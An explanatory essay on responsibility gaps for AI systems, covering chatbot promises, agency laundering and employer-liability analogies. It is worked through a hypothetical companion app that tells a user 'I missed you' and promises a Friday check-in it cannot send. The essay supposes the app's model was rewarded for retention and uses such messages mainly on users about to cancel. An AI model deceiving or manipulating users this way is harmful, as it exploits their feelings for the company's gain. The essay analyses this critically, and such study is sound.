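A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but can't fairly do so. The philosopher Andreas Matthias illustrated the problem in 2004 with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned, so Matthias thinks blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. Critics reply that the delay is just an accident.

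Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone doesn't remove responsibility. Someone who chooses to use a machine that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous, is responsible for the harm it does. Similar reasoning applies to the message that no one at the company chose, wrote or foresaw. A company that knows its model improvises affectionate messages can foresee the kind of message it will produce, if not the exact wording.

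Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a different gap concerning speech acts. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or ordering. A person who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour, who has a special right to complain if the promise is broken. Löhr calls such obligations "directed", and contrasts them with the responsibility of a drunk driver, whom the whole community can hold to account.

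Löhr's main example is an imagined assistant, Alexa 2.0, that takes about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, since the device is still learning and they can't make it learn what the owner needs. He concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for this failure, though it would be responsible for a defective device or for racist remarks. If Alexa then says "I promise to be more careful" and repeats the mistake, someone seems to have broken a promise, although no human made one.

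Other philosophers treat the chatbot as a proxy, so that any promise belongs to the people behind it. One of them, Philip Nickel, calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Löhr accepts the proxy view for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he thinks the view fails for most of what a sophisticated chatbot says, so people must either broaden the idea of responsibility to include some chatbots, or accept that chatbots don't really speak and that we have no language for what they do. He prefers to broaden the idea.

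Suppose Ruth's app adds, "I promise to check on you on Friday," and no message comes. Löhr's account explains why a refund might not satisfy Ruth, who feels let down by the app itself. No human made the promise, but that doesn't show that the app can owe her anything. Löhr quotes Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that losing credibility isn't bad for such systems because they have no interests. If they are right, Ruth can call the app unreliable but can't hold it to account as she could a friend.

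We can also describe the message in ways the dilemma leaves out. "The app generated a promise to message Ruth on Friday, but it had no way to send messages" describes what happened without treating the app as a promiser. It also identifies the company's duty to Ruth not to sell her an app that generates promises it has no means of keeping. Löhr's oven example is harder because the device keeps learning after the sale. But a company that adapts its app by storing notes about each user, and can inspect and edit those notes, has more control than Amazon does in his example.

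*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) separates Matthias's gap from two other problems. In a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term, blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control. For Ruth's app, that might be a freelancer who wrote the character's biography. In an "enterprise responsibility gap", an organisation profits from a system but escapes liability because nobody can trace how the harm arose. This is the more serious danger in Ruth's case, because the company earns money from each renewal whether or not anyone can explain the message. The paper recommends assigning liability by outcomes and by who could control the risk beforehand, so that victims don't have to trace the cause to make a claim.

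### Whether calling the app an agent excuses the company

One objection to "the system deceives" is that humanising AI systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility, as Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham explain how this can happen, using the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject without angering the people who teach it. She gives the decision to a committee she knows will abolish the subject, then tells the teachers that the committee decided. She has "laundered" her agency, because the teachers now question the committee when they should be asking for her reasons.

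Their definition has five conditions, which the company behind Ruth's app could meet as follows:

1. The company is morally responsible for how its app greets users.
2. It gives a model a part in choosing the greetings.
3. It presents the model's choices as having some good quality, for instance by calling them "personal".
4. This obscures the company's own part in the result.
5. The company therefore fails to account properly for the greetings.

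Delegating a decision is not in itself laundering. A chair who appoints a committee because she believes in democratic government conceals nothing, even if she can guess the result. Similarly, a company can say that a model chooses its own greetings if it also explains that it rewards the model when users return, and why it does so.

Avoiding the word "agent" doesn't prevent laundering either. Rubel and colleagues quote Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, on the company's higher fares at busy times: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Few people think a market is a person, but the statement draws attention away from the company that designed the pricing system.

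The reply to the objection is that a system can be an agent in the functional sense while its developer remains responsible. Nyholm gives the example of an adult who starts and supervises a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work. The child acts, but we hold the adult responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) treats a system's pursuit of a goal as evidence about the people behind it. If the app uses "I missed you" mainly on users who are about to cancel, an investigator should ask who rewarded it for retaining them. Refusing to describe this pattern as goal-directed could make the company's role harder to see.

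### Testing the comparison with an employee

People often explain this reply by comparing the developer to an employer. Suppose a gym pays its receptionist a bonus for renewals, and he tells every returning member "I missed you" without meaning it. The receptionist deceives the members who believe him. The manager is responsible for the bonus and for letting him continue after learning what he does, but blaming one of them doesn't excuse the other.

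The comparison shows that two parties can contribute to the same deception, but the receptionist, unlike the app in Ruth's case, can understand a complaint, refuse an instruction and pay damages. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that an employer may be liable for its own carelessness in hiring or supervision, or "vicariously", meaning for the employee's act. A victim can then sue both employer and employee. Ruth can't sue the app, so if the company could blame the app for half of the harm, no one would have to compensate her for that half.

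Legal scholars disagree about whether the rules on employers apply to software. Mukherjee and Chang say they don't, because the law defines employees and agents as persons. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can use these and similar rules to attribute the conduct of "non-personal agents" to the people behind them.

An employer can also escape liability when an employee goes off on private business, which lawyers call a "frolic". Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares this to an AI system that drifts from its task. The comparison understates the company's moral responsibility. A receptionist has a life outside the gym and desires that his employer didn't give him, whereas the company chose the app's model, its instructions and the conditions in which it runs. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI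 system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

The comparison therefore supports the claim that functional agency and developer responsibility are compatible, but it understates the developer's share. A developer forms much of the system's behaviour and can change it for every user at once, whereas an employer hires an adult whose character other people and experiences have formed.

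### Common errors

**Sliding from functional to moral agency.** Even if the app manipulated Ruth by selecting the message to bring her back, blaming the app requires a different kind of evidence. Nyholm counts an agent as responsible only if it can understand criticism and can defend or alter its actions in response. He was writing in 2017 about cars, which couldn't take part in such a discussion. A chatbot can produce a fluent defence or apology on request, so its words alone don't show that it meets this condition. A tester would have to check whether criticism changes what the app does later, and even a lasting change might show only that it had stored a new instruction.

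"The company and its AI deceived Ruth" blames two parties for one act, but the reader can't tell what either of them did. Rubel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility is a duty to look after something, as a captain looks after a ship. Causal responsibility means being an important part of the explanation for what happened. Capacity responsibility means having the abilities and information that blame requires. They think a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if all three are present. The table applies them to the case in which a tester reported the message and a manager left it in place before Ruth received it.

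| Party | Role | Cause | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Had a duty to deal with the report | Left the message in place | Knew that it misled users |
| Tester | Had a duty to report the problem, and did | Did not cause the message to continue | Knew, but couldn't remove it |
| App | Had no duty of its own | Generated the message | No one has shown that it has the abilities blame requires |
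| Ruth | Had a duty to take ordinary care | Interpreted the message as loneliness | Didn't know that the app was inactive all week |

A fair sentence would be "The app generated the message, and the manager left it in place after learning that it misled users." It gives the app a causal role without reducing the manager's responsibility. If another company had supplied the model, the writer would also need to say what that company knew and could have changed.

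Disclosure does not solve every case. Telling Ruth "You are talking to an AI" wouldn't help, because she already knows that. "This app does not run between your visits" would correct her belief that it noticed her absence, if she read and understood it. But Bhat and Long cite research suggesting that system disclosures and fine print rarely correct people's informal theories about how a system works once those theories have formed.

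Other users have no false belief to correct. Scientific American reported that users of the companion app Soulmate grieved when it closed in 2023, although those who spoke to the researcher Jaime Banks understood that their companions were not real people. A disclosure also does little for a twelve-year-old who knows the app is a machine and still feels responsible for its supposed loneliness. To help that child, the company has to stop sending the message.
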